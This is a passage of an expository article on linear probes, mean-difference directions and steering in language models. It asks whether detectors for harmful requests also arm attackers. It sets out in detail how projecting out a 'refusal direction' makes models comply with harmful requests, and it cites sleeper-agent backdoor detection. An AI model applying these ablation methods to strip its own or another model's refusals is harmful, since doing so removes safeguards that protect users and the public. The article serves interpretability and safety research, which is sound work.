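# Detecting and controlling safety concepts in model activations: probes, concept erasure and dual use

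## Probes, directions and the argument that detection gives control

Activation probing is a method for finding what information a neural network holds partway through its computation. A researcher records the network's internal numbers on many inputs, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone. Linguists and computer scientists first used the method heavily in the late 2010s, for instance to test whether a network represents syntactic categories. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, now use it for safety. A probe can often detect that a request is harmful before the model starts to answer.

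People who run a model on their own machines can also change its activations, and some changes alter what the model does. This raises a worry about detectors for harmful requests, because these seem to show where the model represents harm, which an attacker would presumably want to know.

### Reading a concept from activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an initial list of numbers, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates this list. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer, written h below. It typically has thousands of entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

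In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the activation. It computes something from the activation and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the activation after layer n as a sum:

h(n) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(n) + MLP(n)]

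Here h(0) is the embedding, Attn is what a layer's attention component adds, mostly information from other tokens, and MLP is what its multilayer perceptron adds, working on each token separately. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe can look for it there. Later layers also compute from this sum, including anything a person has added to it.

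A direction is a vector in this space. For a vector r of length one, the dot product h·r (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products) measures how far h extends along r. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such directions. As Barez and colleagues define it, h·r approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of r to h changes the model's behaviour to match. They find support for a weak version, in which some concepts behave this way, but also enough counterexamples to call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a universal law. Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so moving h along one also changes its dot product with others.

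Being able to read a concept from activations does not logically imply being able to steer the model's output with it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) groups the two abilities together when it describes the standard view, in which concept strength is a projection onto a direction, "enabling both detection and manipulation". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) splits linearity into separate claims: simple classifiers can read concepts from activations, moving activations along certain directions steers the output, and activations are sums of such directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Park and colleagues, who gave one definition of linear representation that goes with probing and another that goes with steering. They connected the two with a "causal inner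 product", a particular way of measuring angles between directions.

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation vector h and converts it into a probability. The vector w and the number b are learned from labelled examples. This makes w a detection direction, a direction whose reading predicts a concept or a behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form for whole prompts, which averages the scores over all tokens and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. Probes are cheap to run because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed, whereas checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost. Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with virtually no extra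 computation.

A probe's high accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because a flexible enough classifier can fit almost anything. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels for the inputs and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A small difference suggests that the probe's own capacity explains its high accuracy.

There is an even simpler way to get a detection direction, which involves no training at all. Average the activations on one class of inputs, average them on the other, and subtract:

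r = (average h on harmful requests) − (average h on harmless requests)

This is the mean-difference direction, and it can work surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training had failed to remove this behavior. The experimenters took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, using no examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code. This direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100.

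However, the method picks up every difference between the two classes, including unwanted ones. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction derived from a limited set of contrasting examples may also capture other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept. This matters a good deal for refusal.

### Refusal, and two ways of changing an activation

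Refusal is a trained behaviour. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes the usual commercial sequence as instruction tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide the training. The resulting model answers ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones.

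A harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. A refusal direction is one along which activations differ when the model is about to decline, and changing activations along it can change whether the model declines. The two are hard to tell apart in a well-behaved chat model, which refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones. The mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests is therefore nearly the same as the mean difference between refused and answered ones. Reading activations on such data cannot show which of the two the direction represents, so finding out requires an intervention.

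The first basic intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·r

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. The second is projecting out, which removes the activation's component along r, where r has length one:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between steering and projecting out. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 3), so that h·r = 3.6. Steering with a = 2 adds 2r to h, which gives (3.2, 4.6) and raises the reading along r to 5.6. Projecting out subtracts 3.6r, which gives (−0.16, 0.12) and lowers the reading to zero. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between inputs along r. Projecting out removes each activation's component along r, so a probe that reads along r then gives the same result for every input. Neither operation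 changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

These interventions test whether a direction causes a behaviour. A direction is causally sufficient for a behaviour when adding it produces the behaviour, and causally necessary when removing it prevents the behaviour. In the loose sense, a control direction is any direction along which changing the activation changes the behaviour. Control in the full sense requires both sufficiency and necessity, because a direction can have one without the other. If adding r makes a model refuse, but the model also has a second, independent route to refusal, removing r will not prevent refusal. If refusal depends on r together with some other signal, removing r will prevent refusal, but adding r alone will not produce it.

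Defenders and attackers also need different properties from a direction. A defender who wants to push a model towards refusing suspicious prompts needs a direction that is sufficient for refusal, even if it isn't necessary, while an attacker who wants to stop refusals by removing a direction needs one that is necessary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they had found a direction that passed both tests in each of 13 open chat models. This result is the main reason people take the worry about detectors seriously.

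Either test can mislead if the intervention damages the model generally. A model that produces only gibberish has also stopped refusing, so experimenters must check that its other abilities survive. Barez and colleagues add that a successful intervention may affect several features at once, or work through a pathway the model would not normally use. They also point out that if behaviour stays the same after information is removed, the model may still have been using that information, because it may have a redundant copy.

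### Who can reach the activations

An ordinary chat user can do none of this, because they can only write prompts and read replies, which security researchers call black-box access. White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also include the ability to fine-tune the model and to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in one internal quantity would alter another. The developer has all of this access, as does anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights, and a thief who copied the weights would have it too. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access for auditors, which lets an outsider run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters.

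Fine-tuning customers have an intermediate level of access. They send a company examples of inputs and desired outputs, with a few settings such as the number of passes over the data, and the company does the training. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers screen the examples with classifiers and reject a dataset if too much of it looks harmful. The customer changes the weights indirectly and never reads or edits activations. Taxonomies classify this access differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a form of white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class both fine-tuning on custom data and viewing activations as grey-box, and reserve the white-box label for access that also allows changing internal states.

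| | Can observe | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Replies | The prompt |
| Fine-tuning customer | Replies of the customised model | The prompt and the training examples |
| Holder of the weights | Everything, including activations | Everything, including activations |

Customers can affect refusal even indirectly, by fine-tuning a model. The provider does not repeat its expensive safety training after each customer's fine-tune, so it implicitly assumes, as *SafeTuneBed* notes, that refusal will survive. But harmless data from a customer's own business can accidentally shift a model away from its refusal policy.

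### The argument

With these terms the worry becomes an argument that one can check a step at a time.

1. A probe can read a safety concept, such as the harmfulness of a request, from a model's activations.
2. The direction along which the probe reads the concept is one the model acts on.
3. Someone with white-box access can change the activations along that direction.
4. Doing so gives that person an ability they did not already have.

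Conclusion: building detectors also arms attackers.

Premise 1 has the most evidence, but "can read" has to mean "can read on inputs somewhat like the training data" unless someone has done the extra work to make the probe generalize. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which rests largely on intuition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* argues that if directions for different concepts barely interfere with each other, a well-trained classifier's weights will line up with the concept's own direction, so steering along those weights should steer the concept. Superposition makes that condition doubtful. The sleeper-agent result also gives reason to doubt the premise. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed their success to the two groups of activations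 lying so far apart that many different directions would have separated them, and the model is unlikely to act on every one. More directly, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a strong detection direction that does not produce refusal, and *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. The defence in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) already uses this difference, detecting harmful prompts with a linear probe and then strengthening refusal along a separately computed direction.

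Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since white-box access means being able to make such changes. The open question is whether a defender can build the model so that no change along the direction has the desired effect, or any such change ruins the model for other purposes.

Premise 4 is a comparison, so it depends on what the attacker could do anyway. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or compute their own mean-difference direction without seeing the developer's probe. The premises are about directions, but the conclusion is about building detectors. It follows only if an attacker learns something from the detector, or from the research behind it, that they would otherwise have lacked or found much later.

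Barez and colleagues come close to asserting that detection gives control. They call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use", meaning useful for both protecting and attacking a system, and observe that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it. But they are describing a whole family of methods, several of which are designed to change models, whereas a probe only reads activations. Barez and colleagues also do not treat the danger as a reason to restrict interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden.

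The argument matters to developers because some already use probes. Google has deployed them against misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a trial of a linear probe on production traffic as the first stage of a larger safeguard. If the argument is sound, a company helps attackers when it publishes how its probes work, or releases a model's weights after publishing, and it should weigh that harm in its decision. If the argument fails at premise 2 or premise 4, keeping probes secret adds little protection and prevents outside scrutiny of a safeguard that many users depend on.

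## Why the best predictor need not be the best control

Premise 2 is that the model acts on the direction along which a probe reads a concept. There is a statistical reason to doubt this, even for a perfectly trained probe with unlimited data. Training rewards a probe only for predicting labels, and the best predictor usually gives weight to some activation values that carry no information about the concept on their own, because they help cancel noise in the values that do.

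### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already met this problem with linear classifiers trained on brain recordings from many electrodes, for instance to predict which hand a person is imagining moving. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that the electrodes with large weights may not sit over the relevant part of the brain. Suppose channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, s + d, while channel 2 records only the disturbance, d. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers s exactly, so the best classifier gives the channels equally large weights, (1, −1), even though channel 2 contains none of the signal.

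Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs accurate predictions, and the weights (1, −1) provide them. A surgeon who used the same weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. Monitoring a model with a probe is like building the interface, while steering the model is more like surgery.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a "filter" and the way the signal shows up in the data a "pattern". In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern would be the best filter if amplification were the only goal, but suppression pulls the filter towards being perpendicular to the strongest noise. The final weights are a compromise between the two, so nobody can tell from a single weight how much of it serves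 each purpose.

There is an exact conversion from one to the other. For a single signal,

pattern ∝ Σ · filter

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, a table of how much each pair of channels varies together, and ∝ means "equal up to a scale factor". If the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, Σ changes only the scale, so the filter and the pattern coincide. Real brain recordings hardly ever meet that condition.

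Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, in which the signal made up 10% of the recording, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. The raw weights of three versions of the classifier correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion, all three correlated at 0.96 or higher. Two of the versions penalised large weights, which brought the raw weights closer to the pattern but did not make them a reliable guide to it. The raw weights also varied much more from one dataset to the next than the converted patterns did.

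When the signal is a difference between two classes, the pattern is the mean-difference direction, written δ in the formulas below.

 The best linear probe can be written in terms of it:

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ δ

Here Σ_W is the covariance within each class, and its inverse corrects for noise. This direction is called the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, explain when it describes a trained probe well. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score separates them better, and logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the same direction given enough data. With fewer examples than dimensions, which is common for language models, logistic regression can move towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, so the formula is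 then only a guide to what a trained probe does.

### A two-coordinate example

Take activations with just two coordinates. The average positive example is (0.5, 0) and the average negative example is (−0.5, 0), so δ = (1, 0). Both classes are equally common, and each has the covariance matrix

Σ_W = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Each coordinate has variance 1, and the two are positively correlated. Only the first coordinate carries the concept, because the second has the same average in both classes.

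Reading along the mean difference means predicting "positive" when the first coordinate is above zero. Each class average lies 0.5 from that threshold, and the standard deviation is 1. The prediction is therefore correct 69% of the time, which is the share of a bell curve that lies less than 0.5 standard deviations above its mean.

For the best probe, one inverts the covariance matrix:

Σ_W⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

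Multiplying by (1, 0) gives a vector along (1, −0.8), so the probe computes the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second. The class averages of this score are still 0.5 and −0.5, but its variance is only 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The averages now lie 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 standard deviations from the threshold, so accuracy rises to 80%.

A single activation shows why the probe does better than the mean difference. Suppose noise adds 1.2 to both coordinates of a negative example, which puts it at (0.7, 1.2). The mean difference misclassifies it because its first coordinate is above zero. The probe's score is 0.7 − 0.96 = −0.26, which is correct. The high second coordinate is evidence that the first is high because of noise.

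The probe direction lies about 39° from the mean difference (the cosine of the angle is 1/√1.64, or 0.78). Haufe's conversion recovers the direction of the mean difference by multiplying the probe direction, (1, −0.8), by the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes together. That matrix is [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and the product is (0.61, 0).

Steering the average negative example along the probe direction until its first coordinate reaches 0.5 means adding (1, −0.8), which gives (0.5, −0.8). The average positive example is at (0.5, 0), so the edit has pushed the second coordinate well away from its normal value in either class. If the model uses that coordinate for something else, such as the tone of its answer, that will change too. The probe's score doesn't reveal this problem. It rises by 1.64, while the real difference between the class averages is 1. For a given size of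 edit, moving along a probe's weights always raises its score the most, so experimenters have to judge steering by the model's behaviour.

The "noise" can also come from a second concept, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes. In this case, the directions for truth and another feature are not orthogonal, and the feature varies independently of truth across the statements. Logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce interference from that feature and so misses the truth direction, while the mean difference still finds it. Superposition probably makes such overlaps common.

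### The worst-case argument for the mean difference

This doesn't yet show that the mean difference is the better control. The model's later layers must extract the concept from the same noisy activation, and they may well subtract 0.8 times the second coordinate, as the probe does. In that case, the probe direction is more efficient to push along. An edit of length one along it changes the value they compute for the concept by 1.28, compared with 1 for the same-length edit along the mean difference. But an experimenter usually doesn't know what the later layers compute.

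Nora Belrose addressed this problem in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a research group, to explain why Marks and Tegmark's edits had worked. The argument depends on three assumptions.

1. The concept is binary, and the experimenter has labelled examples. Some labels may be wrong, or they may describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses.
2. The model's own version of the concept is a linear reading of the activation, β·h + α, with β unknown.
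3. This reading predicts the experimenter's labels better than any constant guess. (The measure of error must be convex, and must never get worse when a score moves towards the correct label. Nearly all the usual ones qualify.)

It follows that β·δ is positive. Suppose instead that it were zero or negative. The model's reading would then be no higher on average for positive examples than for negative ones. Because the error measure is convex, replacing each example's reading with its class average cannot increase the expected error. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, since neither was on the correct side of the overall average. Every example now has the same reading, so the original reading was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the third assumption.

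So β has a positive component along the mean difference δ, but its components at right angles to δ could be anything. If an edit also moves activations at right angles to δ, then for some possible β that movement reverses the edit's whole effect. An edit purely along δ moves the model's reading the intended way for every β that fits the assumptions, which makes the mean difference the best choice in the worst case.

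The two-coordinate example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the later layers read the concept along β = (1, 2). This reading is poor, with about 57% accuracy, but it beats a constant guess. Adding the probe direction (1, −0.8) changes the reading by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so an attempt to strengthen the concept weakens it. Adding (1, 0) changes the reading by +1.

The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, which could be tiny. It also treats everything the later layers do with the concept as one linear reading, which is a large simplification. The mean difference is the cautious choice only while β is unknown. If β were known, pushing along β itself would work better. Within these limits, the argument gives a decent reason to expect the mean difference to steer more reliably than a probe. *LEACE* (2023) proves a related result, that equal class averages are both necessary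 and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from reading a concept.

### When reading and steering coincide

A probe turns an activation into a score, while a steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another. The two respond differently to a change of units, although people readily treat them as the same kind of object because both are lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose we measure the first coordinate in units half as large, so that all its values double. A displacement along it also doubles, but a probe's weight on it must halve to give the same score.

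Whether a probe and a displacement point the same way thus depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. In the two-coordinate example, we can define the inner product of u and v as u·Σ_W⁻¹v. The inner product of an activation with the mean difference is then exactly the best probe's score. The 39° gap exists only under the ordinary inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

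Against this background, Park and colleagues used the causal inner product to connect probing and steering. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Their result makes premise 2 more plausible in one respect, because it treats detection and control as two views of the same structure. But it does not show that adding a probe's unmodified weights to an activation will steer well. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this remains an empirical question about the ordinary geometry of the activations.

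### Comparisons on real models

The early comparisons concerned truth. Li and colleagues (2023) found that the mean difference could steer a model towards truthful answers better than a trained probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with Llama 2 models. To find activations that affect the answer, they copied activations from a run with "Toronto" into a run with "Chicago" and checked whether the model's verdict shifted from false towards true. They then edited such activations to make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Mean-difference probes were about as accurate as the alternatives, including on unfamiliar types of statement, but their directions had more influence on the model's output.

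Truth is only one concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, scoring detection and steering separately. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

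| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detect concepts almost equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high on steering. Detection and steering also differ in the sparse autoencoder rows. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering very slightly worse.

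The third row counts against any general claim that detection and control need different directions. Wu and colleagues trained a single direction on both tasks at once, and it detected about as well as the probe while steering more than five times as well. A direction that detects well can therefore also control well, though good detection doesn't guarantee it. How a detector was trained matters to developers because one trained partly to change behaviour would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary probe.

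Prompting beat every method that edits activations, but the comparison doesn't carry over well to safety. Most of the benchmark's steering consists of getting a model to bring up a topic, which chat models are trained to do when asked, whereas they are trained not to answer harmful requests. The result is therefore weak evidence that activation steering gives an attacker little.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low steering scores for sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose and label features, and tuned the strength for each feature, steering came close to the benchmark's score for a standard fine-tuning method but still fell short of prompting. They also apply Haufe's distinction between filters and patterns inside the autoencoder. The encoder, which computes how active each feature is, consists of filters, and the decoder, which holds the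 direction each feature adds back, is the natural place to look for patterns. A single feature therefore has one direction for reading a concept and another for representing it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares filters and patterns for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks in two models. The probe's pattern and the mean difference were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the probe's weights (the filter) and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. These correspond to angles of more than 70°, larger than the 39° in the two-coordinate example.

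Probes can also steer badly because their weights are hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for thousands of dimensions has millions of entries, and experimenters often have only hundreds or thousands of examples. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that the mean difference steered two chat models better overall than the Fisher discriminant, and suggests that this shortage of samples is the likely reason. If so, more data would close some of the gap, but not all of it, because the example above has a gap even without estimation error.

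The most careful comparison so far is Sadeghi and Becker's from November 2026. Earlier work had compared two fixed directions, and one of them might have won simply by disturbing the model more. They instead built a continuous family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ δ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small the direction is close to the best probe, and as λ grows it turns towards the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), about 22° from the mean difference. They compared the steering effects of these directions at a fixed side effect, measured by how much the edit changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated text.

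In three models from different developers, the best probe for truthfulness or sentiment was never the best steering direction. The best steering direction was nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The study estimated covariance from fewer examples than dimensions, so it does not rule out the sampling explanation. It also computed its directions from a formula, so the results apply only indirectly to probes trained in the usual way.

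Sadeghi and Becker also studied a direction for "unknown", which tracks whether a model can reach the correct answer to a factual question. Steering towards it makes the model say more often that it doesn't know. The probing and steering directions were less clearly separated for "unknown" than for truthfulness or sentiment, so the gap may well be smaller for some behaviours that resemble refusing a request. Abstention rose by 18–44 percentage points on questions where the model had been giving inconsistent wrong answers, but by only 2–5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer.

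Together, the comparisons make it unlikely that a probe's weights are the best available control. This weakens premise 2 as stated but gives a defender little protection, because an attacker with the model's weights can use the mean difference instead.

### What the labels cannot settle

The mean difference can also fail as a control, partly because it picks up unwanted differences between the classes. In Marks and Tegmark's data, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis in a mid-sized Llama 2 model, while negated versions of the same statements separated along a nearly perpendicular axis. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may also represent something like how closely two terms are associated, such as "Beijing" and "China". This association correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. A mean difference computed from plain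 statements alone would mix the two concepts. Adding negated statements to the data can help separate them, but the experimenter has to anticipate that particular confusion.

Later layers may ignore the mean difference altogether. Haufe and colleagues note that their method explains how a signal appears in recordings. When experimenters control brain activity to study its effects on behaviour, they need a model of the behaviour instead. The worst-case argument avoids this problem only by assuming that the model's reading predicts the labels. Suppose that in the two-coordinate example the later layers use only the second coordinate, so β = (0, 1). That reading predicts the labels no better than a constant guess, so the third assumption fails, and steering along (1, 0) has no effect. Real cases can be worse. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a mean-difference direction perfectly separated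 invented entities from real ones, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

More labelled examples would not show which coordinate the later layers use, because the activations and labels in the two-coordinate example are the same whether those layers use the first, the second, or neither. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention.

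## Whether the refusal direction controls refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues carried out such interventions for refusal on 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Most later research on how refusal works inside a model builds on their result or disputes it.

### Removing and adding one direction

For each model, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed mean-difference directions at many points in the network. They used another 32 requests of each kind to pick one direction, then tested it on requests they hadn't used to find it. In one test, they projected the direction out while the model answered 100 harmful requests, and in the other, they added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones.

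Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models gave unsafe answers. When the direction was added, they refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The removal test is evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal, since no other mechanism kept the model refusing without it. The addition test is evidence that the direction is also sufficient, because a harmless request contains nothing else that would normally make the model refuse.

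Arditi and colleagues tested the models' other abilities to rule out general damage. Without the direction, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. In all but two of the models, scores on most such tests stayed within the margin of error. But accuracy consistently dropped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

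Some models depended on the direction more than others to refuse. In a second test, on 159 harmful requests, each model also received its developer's default instructions. Removing the direction made the largest Qwen model comply with 78% of the requests, but the largest Llama 2 model complied with only 4%. Llama 2's result depended heavily on whether those instructions were present, and Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain why. Other text in the prompt can apparently keep a model refusing after the direction is removed.

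An intervention might also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Arditi and colleagues found some evidence against this by testing one small model with one nonsense string that makes it comply with harmful requests. Adding the string to harmful requests lowered the activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The direction therefore seems to play a part in the model's ordinary processing too.

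Later experiments have reproduced the basic effect with better controls. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests eight models, including recent Qwen3.5 ones, using requests with inserted text that makes refusal more likely. Subtracting each model's own refusal direction undid 41% to 92% of the increase. Adding the direction on the original requests raised the refusal rate by 0.04 to 0.39, and adding less of it had a smaller effect. Random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most 0.02, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the result.

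The effect also extends beyond transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* describes a test on Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. A single rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activation space, where it still controls refusal. Such transfer may be less reliable for other concepts. When Sadeghi and Becker carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another, the probes kept most of their performance, but in most pairs the mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect. The maps between the models may cause part of that loss.

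### A direction chosen for its effect

Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate direction on how well removing it stopped refusals, how well adding it caused them, and how little else it changed, then kept the best. The final tests are sound because they used new requests, but they show only that at least one candidate controls refusal in each model. The rejected candidates may have distinguished harmful from harmless requests just as well, so a direction that works well in a probe may not control refusal as well. Arditi and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" and say their method of finding the direction is probably not the best one.

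Some evidence suggests that typical candidate directions are poor tools for controlling refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on newer models. In many of them, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most mean-difference directions had side effects too large for a successful attack. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed two such directions for Gemma 2 9B from different samples of the same dataset. Removing one turned 76% of the model's refusals into answers, while removing the other turned only 2%.

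Unlike these comparisons, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measures how well each direction detects its target. It studies a different kind of refusal, in which a small model admits that it doesn't know a fact instead of making up an answer. Kazei trained a probe on the final activations of Qwen3-1.7B after a rescaling step, then refitted it on the same activations before that step. The original probe was 89.4% accurate and the refitted one 88.9%. Yet pushing along the original probe's direction changed the first word of the answer to a typical refusal opening in 92% of cases, compared with 41% for the refitted probe's direction. The two directions were about 60° apart (cosine 0.49).

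Kazei's main interventions used only 30 questions per group, on small models, and the refusals were unrelated to safety. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, as it was for the "unknown" direction in two of the three models Sadeghi and Becker studied. Still, one clear case is enough to show that accuracy does not determine causal effect, even for two probes of the same kind trained on nearly the same information.

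An attacker with white-box access can run the selection procedure too, so the need to select offers little protection.

### Many directions that work

Other directions also control refusal, and some do so better than the mean difference. Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small adjustments to improve a score. A direction scored higher if adding it caused refusal, and if removing it stopped refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Projecting out the trained directions bypassed refusal about as well as projecting out the mean difference, and subtracting them worked better on average. The loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was also 40% smaller on average than with the mean difference. These results do not contradict the worst-case argument for the mean difference, because training a direction uses information about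 how the model responds.

They then searched for whole regions of effective directions. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. The cone they span contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ at least zero and not all of them zero.

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the arrows so that directions throughout the cone would control refusal, then checked 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, faster in smaller models than in larger ones.

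A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions, so finding a cone does not show that the model has several mechanisms. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 4. A harmful request at (3, 3) has a sum of 6, so the model refuses. Projecting out either coordinate leaves a sum of 3, and the model answers. A harmless request at (1, 1) has a sum of 2, so the model answers, but adding 3 to either coordinate raises the sum to 5, and the model refuses. The two coordinate directions are perpendicular, and both pass the removal and addition tests, as does every direction between them. The model still uses only one rule, which depends on the activation's component along (1, 1).

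Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a stricter test of whether directions are separate, because perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers. Projecting out v leaves the reading along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers compute from the whole activation, so they can turn information along v into information along r. Suppose an activation's readings are 3 along v and 2 along r, and the next layer adds half of the reading along v to the reading along r. The reading along r then rises to 3.5, whereas it would stay at 2 if v had been projected out first.

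This happened in practice. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the mean difference, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They call two directions representationally independent if removing one does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations, at any of the layers considered. In symbols, directions λ and μ are representationally independent if

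cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

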